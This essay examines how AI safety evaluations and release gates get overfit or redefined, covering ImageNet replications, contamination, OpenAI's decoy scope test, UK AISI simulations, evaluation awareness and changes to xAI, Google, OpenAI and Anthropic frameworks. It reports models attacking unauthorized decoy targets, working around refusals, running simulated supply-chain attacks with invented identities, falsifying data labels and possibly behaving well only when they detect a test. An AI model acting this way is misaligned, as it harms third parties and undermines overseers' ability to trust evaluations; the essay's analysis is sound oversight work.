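The best-known check on adaptive overfitting comes from image recognition, where researchers compared their models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly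 the same order.

Each point of improvement on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. If years of selection had caused the fall, the newest models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in submissions to a real competition on Kaggle.

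This result favors relative release gates over absolute ones. A candidate that beat the incumbent on the old photographs would usually have beaten it on the new ones too, but many models that met an 80% minimum on the old test fell below it on the new one.

Safety suites are probably more vulnerable to overfitting than ImageNet. Developers often read the failures and train against them, which image researchers did not do with test photographs. The suites are also much smaller. For 1,000 adaptive queries, √(k/n) is 0.14 on ImageNet's 50,000 test images but 2.2 on a suite of 200 prompts, a value too large for the formula to guarantee anything.

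Language models add another difficulty, contamination, where test items or their solutions appear in the training data. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular mathematics test for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Removing exact copies of test items from the training data may not be enough. Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a small model on reworded test questions in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) and raised its scores to about the level of GPT-4.

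OpenAI found a large gap of this kind in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when allowed more steps, so the two models kept their order here too. Some of the 20 new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

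### The scope test for GPT-6 Astra

ExploitBench measures capability. A safety test of the same model has caused more argument. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

OpenAI built that test after the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. In each problem, the agent has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. This decoy, or honeypot, had a security flaw that made it easier to exploit than the assigned target. A well-behaved agent should leave it alone no matter how often it fails at the real task.

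OpenAI reported a rate of 48% for Sol on this test in its launch announcement, 55.4% in the system card, and 59.6% in a later appendix that used an updated version of the test. The card's figure is for maximum reasoning effort, while the announcement uses each model's best result at any effort level, so 48% is probably Sol's lowest rate. Astra's rate is zero in all three places, although it had many chances to try the decoy because it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

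Critics noticed that Astra improved less on tests that look more like ordinary work, and suspected that OpenAI had fixed the behavior that caused the scandal but not the tendency behind it. The table shows the rates of bad behavior that OpenAI reported for both models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the decoy, maximum effort | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Working around a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | 100% |
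| Working around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same, with the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The critics are right about the pattern. In office work, the reduction shrinks from 82% to 63% under the settings that users get, because the rules on asking for approval already prevented many of Sol's mistakes. In the replayed tasks, serious flags fell from 73 to 34 out of 54,218. That drop is too large to be chance, but nearly half the flags remained. Astra also searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

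The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not train Astra on the decoy test, which would be the simplest form of overfitting. OpenAI says it did not build any training exercises to target the test or reproduce the incident, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The results on refusals and warnings are stronger evidence. OpenAI built those two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned their items, yet it improved on both. Lucky selection among checkpoints is also a poor explanation, because a model with a true rate near 50% would rarely show a rate of zero by chance on a test of reasonable size.

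Broader overfitting is harder to rule out. If the training covered many situations where an agent could cheat on a test, Astra may have learned not to tamper with tests without becoming equally careful elsewhere. It would then score perfectly on the decoy and improve less on everything else.

### The British simulations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in a situation similar to the original incident. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. In some runs, Astra invented identities, made useful contributions to an open-source project to win its maintainers' trust, and then tried to slip in malicious code.

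A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's decoy test produced the reverse ranking. Production safeguards don't explain the difference, because both tests ran without them.

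OpenAI reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but in some cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. So it seems to obey clear rules nearly always, and to break rules more often when it has to infer them. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since OpenAI intended the decoy to test restrictions that nobody had spelled out.

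Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a much higher figure than 12%. The two figures may come from different batches of runs, since 29.2% matches 146 out of 500 but no whole number out of 499. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the 12%, and its own account came out more than three weeks later. AISI may also have used a wider definition of an attack. Until someone explains the gap, it is safest to treat the rate under those conditions as between about 12% and 29%, and to rely more on the comparison with earlier models.

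The results suggest that Astra improved on several kinds of behavior, including some its developers had not yet written tests for, but that the improvement did not carry over to a situation very similar to the one that prompted the work. The fall from 48% to 0% is a poor measure of how much Astra improved, because the decoy test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

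### Models that recognize tests

Another explanation for Astra's perfect score is that the model knew it was being tested. Transformer called the most important evidence for Astra's alignment "questionable at best", since the model may have been pretending to behave well to pass.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognizes as tests, r its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate when it doesn't recognize a test. Then

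measured failure rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and fails 4% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes half the tests, the company measures a failure rate of 2%. If its successor recognizes 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by 80%, to 0.4%, while the failure rate for users stays at 4%.

More prompts won't help, because the error comes from how the model treats tests, not from chance. Secret prompts won't help much either if they still look like tests. A gate can even make the error worse, because a company that repeatedly picks the candidate with the lowest measured failure rate may unintentionally favor candidates that recognize more tests.

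Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. In one experiment, Astra falsified data labels far less often than Sol, in 17 of 10,000 runs compared with 36 of 100. Because Astra recognized tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI similarly suggests that, in general, tests in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded should be treated much like tests it saw during training.

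One response is to discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this with the replayed coding tasks, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is some of the best evidence that the improvement there is real. But the filter misses runs in which a model suspects a test and doesn't write that down. In an experiment on reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. So when Astra doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it didn't suspect one than it would be for Sol.

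Some critics worry more about a score of exactly zero failures than about a partial improvement. They argue that a model that had become more careful would still slip occasionally, while one trying not to get caught would behave perfectly wherever detection was certain. But a model that had learned a clear rule might also score zero, so the score alone doesn't favor either explanation much.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it was rightly convinced that no real system was at stake, the results would be weaker evidence of what it would do to a real one. AISI was cautious about drawing this conclusion because, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment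 as simulated before attacking real targets. A belief that the scenario is fake could have lowered Astra's rate on OpenAI's test and raised it on AISI's.

### When one test finds the fault and confirms the repair

It was also hard to judge the repair of a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asked the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. It ran the test with the separate filters for biological requests off, to see what the model itself would refuse. An early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests.

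Previous models had done far better. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of Sol intended for launch refused the task outright, and earlier test versions of other models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request with the filters off. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user a method that works on dangerous sequences.

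SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6. With the filters off, the new variant refused 100% of the requests on the same test.

This is a success for outside testing, but the 100% score is the same kind of evidence as the 200 repaired prompts. OpenAI could have achieved it by restoring a general reluctance to help with screening evasion, or by teaching the model to recognize requests like SecureBio's. The first explanation is plausible because earlier models had refused everything, so OpenAI may only have had to restore what it had lost. SecureBio describes its test variants as sharing one underlying model with different safeguards, so the repair may not have involved much retraining. A new set of requests on the same theme, unknown to OpenAI, would have been a better check.

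In the versions with full protection, the filters blocked every request both before and after the repair. The weakness would have mattered mainly to users who bypassed the filters with a jailbreak or had permission to work without them.

### Remedies and what they cost

A company can reduce overfitting by holding some prompts back from its developers. If it has 400 prompts, it could give developers 200 and use the other 200 only to decide on release. This makes the gate less precise, because the standard error on 200 prompts is about 1.4 times that on 400. If developers look at the failures on the held-out prompts, they can overfit to those too, and the company then has to write new ones.

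OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests used held-out prompts, half of them from an attacking model that had not produced any training data. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of requests, depending on the category. This is a stronger result than a perfect score on old jailbreaks would be. The comparison with Sol, which refused only 5.8% in one category, is less informative because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

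Replacing some test prompts at each release limits how long developers can adapt to any one of them. If a company replaces the oldest quarter of a 3,000-prompt test each time, no prompt stays in use for more than four releases. The retired prompts can go into the open regression suite, where developers may train on them. But the company has to write 750 new prompts per release, which takes 250 hours if an expert spends 20 minutes on each, before anyone checks the grading. It also has to run the incumbent model on the new prompts. Frequent changes also make it easier for a company to weaken a test on purpose.

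Tests built from recent events, such as the new version of ExploitBench, largely avoid contamination for a while. They tend to be small, because a limited number of suitable flaws become known in three months. Nobody knows in advance how hard a new test will be, so an absolute minimum score carried over from the old test may be too strict or too lax. Once the flaws and their solutions are public, the next model's training data will probably include them.

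Replaying real usage makes a test harder to recognize. For the comparison with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI took past conversations between its own employees and its coding agent, removed the last turn, and had each model produce a new one. A simulator supplied the tool responses, and a monitor graded the model's actions. To check the realism, OpenAI showed Sol the original and replayed endings in pairs and asked it to pick the genuine one. Sol chose Astra's new turn 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations.

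A replay also covers only what people have already asked for. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and few of them were trying to misuse the agent. Because each model wrote only the last turn, problems that build up over a long task could easily go unnoticed. Serious failures are rare even in a sample of this size, and the monitor that flags them relies partly on written reasoning, which has become less informative. Using customers' conversations would make the sample more representative but would somewhat reduce their privacy.

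Finally, an outside group can own the test. It can keep the items away from the developers and has less to gain from a pass. AISI's simulations show how much the result can change when somebody else designs the scenario. But outside testers depend on the company for access and time. Apollo, for example, could not compare Astra's awareness of tests with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Outside ownership also protects a test only while its items stay secret, and a tester who finds a dangerous fault has good reason to describe it in detail.

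A tester could guard against overfitting by writing two sets of requests, reporting the failures from one and saving the other to check the repair. SecureBio had one week between receiving the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, so it would have needed the second set ready before it knew which failures the first would reveal.

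## Narrowing and redefining the tests

Instead of overfitting a model to a test, a company can change the test so that the model passes, for example by exempting the model, moving the limit or grading the answers more leniently. This may be much cheaper than making the model safer, and to outsiders it can look just like an honest correction.

### Why changing the test can pay

Suppose a candidate model has failed a gate. Releasing it is worth V to the company, making it safe enough to pass would cost c, and changing the test so that the model passes would cost g. The company can give up and gain nothing, improve the model and gain V − c, or change the test and gain V − g. Changing the test is the most profitable choice whenever g is less than both c and V.

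For example, suppose the release is worth $100 million, retraining would cost $30 million including the delay, and changing the test would take $2 million of staff time. The company gains $70 million by improving the model and $98 million by changing the test. The risk of getting caught adds to g, but if outsiders notice such changes 20% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $140 million before retraining became the better choice. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far below that and may not apply if the developer rewrites its framework first.

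The incentive is strongest just below the threshold. With a safety minimum of 90, a company whose model scores 89.9 gains all of V by raising the score a tenth of a point, while a company whose model scores 92 gains nothing from two more points. Any yes-or-no decision has such a threshold, including one based on a weighted average. But under an average, a company that falls short can make up the difference with capability, which it wants to improve anyway. Under a non-compensatory gate, it can pass only by making the model safer or the test easier.

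This pressure can affect people who have no intention of cheating. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky said the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

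The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A safety score usually rises because the model has become safer when nothing depends on the score, but once a launch depends on it, people have a reason to look for other ways to raise it.

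Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version, an employee puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer pays a for each unit of the first and b for each unit of the second, and effort is equally tiring on both. The employee maximizes

a · t₁ + b · t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost of the total effort. If a is greater than b, moving an hour from the second task to the first raises the employee's pay at no extra cost, so the employee does none of the second. When the employer can't measure the second task, b is zero, and any reward for the first has this effect.

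A safety team's measured task might be improving the score on a deception test, while its unmeasured task might be looking for failures that no test covers yet. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus when important work is hard to measure. They also suggested dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. An AI company could apply this by having a separate team, with no stake in the launch, look for new failures.

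### The eight-minute ambulance target

Some of the clearest evidence of how people respond to a cutoff comes from English ambulance services. In the early 2000s, the government required them to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and managers could lose their jobs over the ratings it published. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

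Without a target, the number of calls with each response time should fall fairly smoothly after the peak, with slightly fewer at nine minutes than at eight. But some services reported a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it. The health inspectorate found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes.

The services also had some control over which calls the target covered, because they decided which emergencies were life-threatening. The share of emergencies in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Some of this variation may have been honest disagreement, but a service could improve its results by reclassifying the calls it reached late. Reported performance rose sharply once the target counted toward the ratings, and without better audits nobody could say how much of the improvement was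 real.

An outsider can't easily apply the same check to an AI company. An ambulance service answers thousands of calls a year, enough to show a spike just inside the limit, but an AI company releases perhaps a dozen models, and one score just inside a limit could easily be a coincidence. Outsiders can learn more from any changes the company made to the test.

### Seven ways to change a test

A company can change a gate without touching the model in at least seven ways, and there is a documented case of each.

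| Change | Case |
|---|---|
| Exempt a type of product | xAI released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying |
| Call a new model a variant | Google applied an older model's evaluations to an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| Move a threshold | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research |
| Drop a risk category | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion |
| Weaken the test conditions | Anthropic doubled the maximum time between its evaluations |
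| Relabel a deciding test as informational | Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomy into a "checkpoint" |
| Replace a score with judgment | xAI removed its numerical limit on lying |

The table doesn't show that these changes were evasions. There were good reasons for some of them, and in several cases the company might have released the same models without them.

### What happened to xAI's limit on lying

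xAI (2025) published the framework with its 50% limit on lying on August 20, 2025. The MASK test behind the limit has 1,000 questions. The tester gives the model a reason to lie, asks about its beliefs in a separate conversation, and counts a lie if the model holds consistent beliefs but contradicts them under pressure. Before that, Grok 4 had scored 43%.

| Card date | Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
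|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | MASK |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | MASK |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% | "Modified" MASK |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, multiple agents | Not reported | None |
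| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |

The 71.9% comes from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework. xAI wrote that the result didn't pose serious concerns because the model was for coding and the company didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The framework contained no such exemption. xAI also acknowledged in the card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model, and said it ran most of the usual tests for that reason. In its launch post, xAI said it had quietly released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic", so some people may already have been using it when the company published the limit.

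A separate rule for coding models could be reasonable. MASK measures lying in conversation, and xAI ran it without the software that normally lets the model edit files and run programs. But honesty matters in coding too, since an agent can falsely claim to have fixed a bug. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent. xAI could have set a different limit in advance or replaced MASK with a test of honest reporting on coding tasks, but it did neither.

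The next case attracted less attention. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI offered both modes and didn't explain in the card why the non-reasoning mode could exceed the limit. An instruction to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21% and 54%, so the non-reasoning mode would still have failed. The framework describes such an instruction as one of xAI's safeguards, but xAI's system prompt for this model didn't contain one. The company advised developers who needed a truthful model to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

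Grok 4.1 Thinking then passed with 49%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). If the 1,000 questions are independent, a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 51.6%, so a gate that required 95% confidence that the true rate was below 50% would have blocked the release. A relative gate with a margin under 6 points would also have blocked it, because Grok 4 had a lower rate of lying. Still, a score just below the limit isn't evidence that anyone manipulated it, and xAI reported training the model to be more honest.

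Grok 4.20 did much better, but on a "modified version" of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) doesn't explain the changes, and compares the new model's 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as on the earlier cards. If xAI didn't rerun Grok 4 on the modified test, the comparison may not mean much. The multi-agent version has no score, because the test requires instructions that interfere with those of the individual agents. That is a plausible technical problem, but xAI still released this version without a result on the one honesty test that had a limit.

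When xAI (2025) updated the framework on December 31, it kept the 50% limit, but the new text allows for cases where the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is a model with risky hacking skills that xAI might give to trusted defenders. The gate becomes compensatory whenever xAI invokes this clause.

xAI (2026) then replaced the framework on June 30, 2026. The part on deciding whether a risk is acceptable no longer contains the limit on lying or the limit of 1 in 20 on answering restricted questions about weapons. xAI instead reviews risk tiers and makes "an overall judgment" based on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. Eight days later, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company describes the MASK result as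 a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

Although the timing looks suspicious, Grok 4.5 would probably have passed under the old limit, because Grok 4.20 had been well within it. A company gains little by removing a gate that its model can pass. SpaceXAI also gave a sensible reason for the new grading, which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. But MASK works by giving models a reason to say false things, and a generous definition of role-playing could excuse many of the answers it was designed to catch. Because the company didn't publish a score under the original grading, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop to 0.67% came from the model rather than the change in grading.

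### New models under old names

A company can also avoid a test by treating a new model as a version of one that has already passed. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the watchdog group Gallagher writes about asked for new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied.

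Google later added that further safety testing had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google hasn't confirmed this. But even if Deep Think was running on the older model, its score had more than doubled, and the tests should depend on what the system can do, whatever the company calls it.

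Similarly, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing power on each answer. The Thinking results may not apply to Pro, because more computing power per answer can let a model usually complete a task it would otherwise usually fail. OpenAI may well have tested Pro without publishing the results. If so, the gate may have worked, but outsiders could not check.

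A company can have good reasons for not testing every variant from scratch. It may offer the same model at five levels of reasoning effort, in several products, and update it every few weeks. Testing only the strongest configuration would usually be enough for dangerous capabilities, but not for honesty, since Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers more often in its weaker mode.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, also in February 2026. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet that standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust test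 for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. A company will rarely have to meet a requirement that applies only to models with an ability nobody can measure.

### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It barred the release of any model that still rated High in any category after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 as Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that blocked release.

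On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, and the next day it released two models, o3 and o4-mini. It planned to deal with persuasion by other means, including investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. These measures apply to what customers do, so they can't stop the release of a model that is unusually good at manipulating people, and they don't cover a model that manipulates its user without being asked to.

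No public evidence shows that o3 would have reached High, so the change may not have affected any release. Persuasion is also hard to measure. In one OpenAI test, a model tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. xAI uses the same test and called it "particularly simple" in the Grok 4.20 card. OpenAI also wanted the revised framework to focus on severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible, and mass persuasion would probably work more gradually.

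But a poor test is usually a reason to write a better one. The EU's Code of Practice has since brought the subject back by requiring signatories to consider harmful manipulation, even if they have dropped it from their own lists of risks. xAI's 2026 framework includes it for that reason, and OpenAI has also signed the Code.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023 and publishes a list of the changes and its reasons for them. This makes it easier to criticize than companies that replace a document without comment. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), though the last column is an interpretation.

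| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint; an argued case replaces preset tests; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development; AI research threshold split into two levels | Mostly tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
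| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional commitment to pause; new public risk reports | Looser on release, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
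| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see the unredacted risk reports | Looser |

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board.

Before releasing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its own record and found shortfalls, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to show in one area that its tests gave enough warning. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed requirement for a safety buffer with a more general one. Anthropic said that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the buffer reliably.

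Anthropic relaxed two rules soon after failing to meet them, as the incentive model predicts. But a three-day delay is trivial, and nobody outside the company would have known about the shortfalls if it hadn't disclosed them. Better tests twice a year could also be safer than poor tests four times a year, although a fast-improving model can change a lot in six months.

The same revision changed the response to signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Such signs would originally have triggered stronger safeguards, but under version 2.0 they led to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed those abilities needed the stronger safeguards.

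Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, is harder to judge. Under it, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard, in a launch described in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting help with weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This is a real argument that outsiders can assess, but it would have been just as true months earlier, when no release depended on it.

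### From a commitment to a recommendation

The largest change was version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first policy this commitment included pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest safeguards in the second group.

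Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that its competitors had contained the risk and it had not yet done so itself. Version 3.1 adds that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

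Anthropic announced that it was giving up a commitment and explained why, rather than quietly redefining it. The change removed much of the incentive to understate a model's abilities, because crossing a threshold no longer forces the company to stop, but it also removed the protection that the threshold had offered. Gallagher points out that Anthropic had already published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with SB 53, so the more detailed policy wasn't the one that the law would enforce. Strict promises are easier to change when they are kept in a voluntary document.

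Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old rule's threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle a borderline case, because a company that takes the same precautions on both sides of a threshold has little to gain from concluding that a model falls below it.

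Anthropic has since redefined the AI research threshold several times. Under the current policy, a model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The second condition requires progress to be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If a normal year's progress amounts to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double the rate amounts to an 81-fold increase.

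Version 3.4 settled how the threshold applies when AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools double it, progress continues at its usual rate. The threshold then isn't crossed, even though AI accounts for half of the progress. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect a sudden acceleration. A critic could reply that the shortage might end, and progress would then accelerate even if the tools didn't improve further.

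The definition matters because the remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic intends the threshold to identify. In November 2026, four months after the change, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Anthropic thought future models might soon reach its threshold for recursive self-improvement, though current ones hadn't. Anthropic would have less reason to give this warning if it had changed the threshold to avoid reaching it.

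### The case for changing the rules

Companies wrote their first thresholds with very little evidence. xAI, for example, did not explain how it derived its 50% limit on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from September 2025, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, replacing the limit with something better could improve the framework.

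A rule that nobody can correct is also dangerous because it may keep approving unsafe models after a test has stopped working. Anthropic dropped preset evaluations in 2024 partly because fixed tests can miss new risks as well as be too cautious.

Some corrections make a company look worse, so they can't be explained as a search for an easier test. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had been running its refusal test only on the English prompts, although the full set also included Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. It added the missing languages, disclosed the error in the model card, and reported that the new model answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests. In the card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI had reported a rate of zero.

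### Checks on a revision

Timing is the easiest thing to check, but it can mislead because companies release models so often that many revisions will fall shortly before a launch by chance. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a change on a random date has a 19% chance of falling within the eight days before a release. Over eight revisions, the chance that at least one does is about 82%. The eight-day gaps at Anthropic and xAI are therefore reasons to look more closely, but they don't prove anything. A company can avoid the question by changing the rule only for future candidates and issuing a waiver if it still wants to release the current one.

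The more changes there are, the more informative their direction becomes. If the original thresholds were honest guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lax. If both errors were equally likely, the chance that eight revisions would all loosen the rules would be 1 in 256. Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules. Its clearest relaxations concern rules that could have delayed a release, while several of the stricter changes concern reporting and review. Under commercial pressure, even honest reviewers are likely to lean somewhat toward loosening.

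Published reasons for changing a test help if they concern the test and not the model that failed it. Outsiders can check the claim that "the grader counts role-playing as lying" by reading a sample of answers, whereas "this model is mainly for coding" would excuse any coding model, whatever its score. A good reason should also be just as convincing if the model had passed. Anthropic's explanations usually concern the test, and its changelog shows when an argument appeared. xAI's June 2026 framework gives no reason for removing the limit on lying.

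Outsiders could also control the thresholds, which would make it harder for a company to change them. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set them. Gallagher suggests a body like the independent board that writes American accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Either arrangement would need a quick way to correct mistakes, or companies would be stuck with tests they knew were bad.

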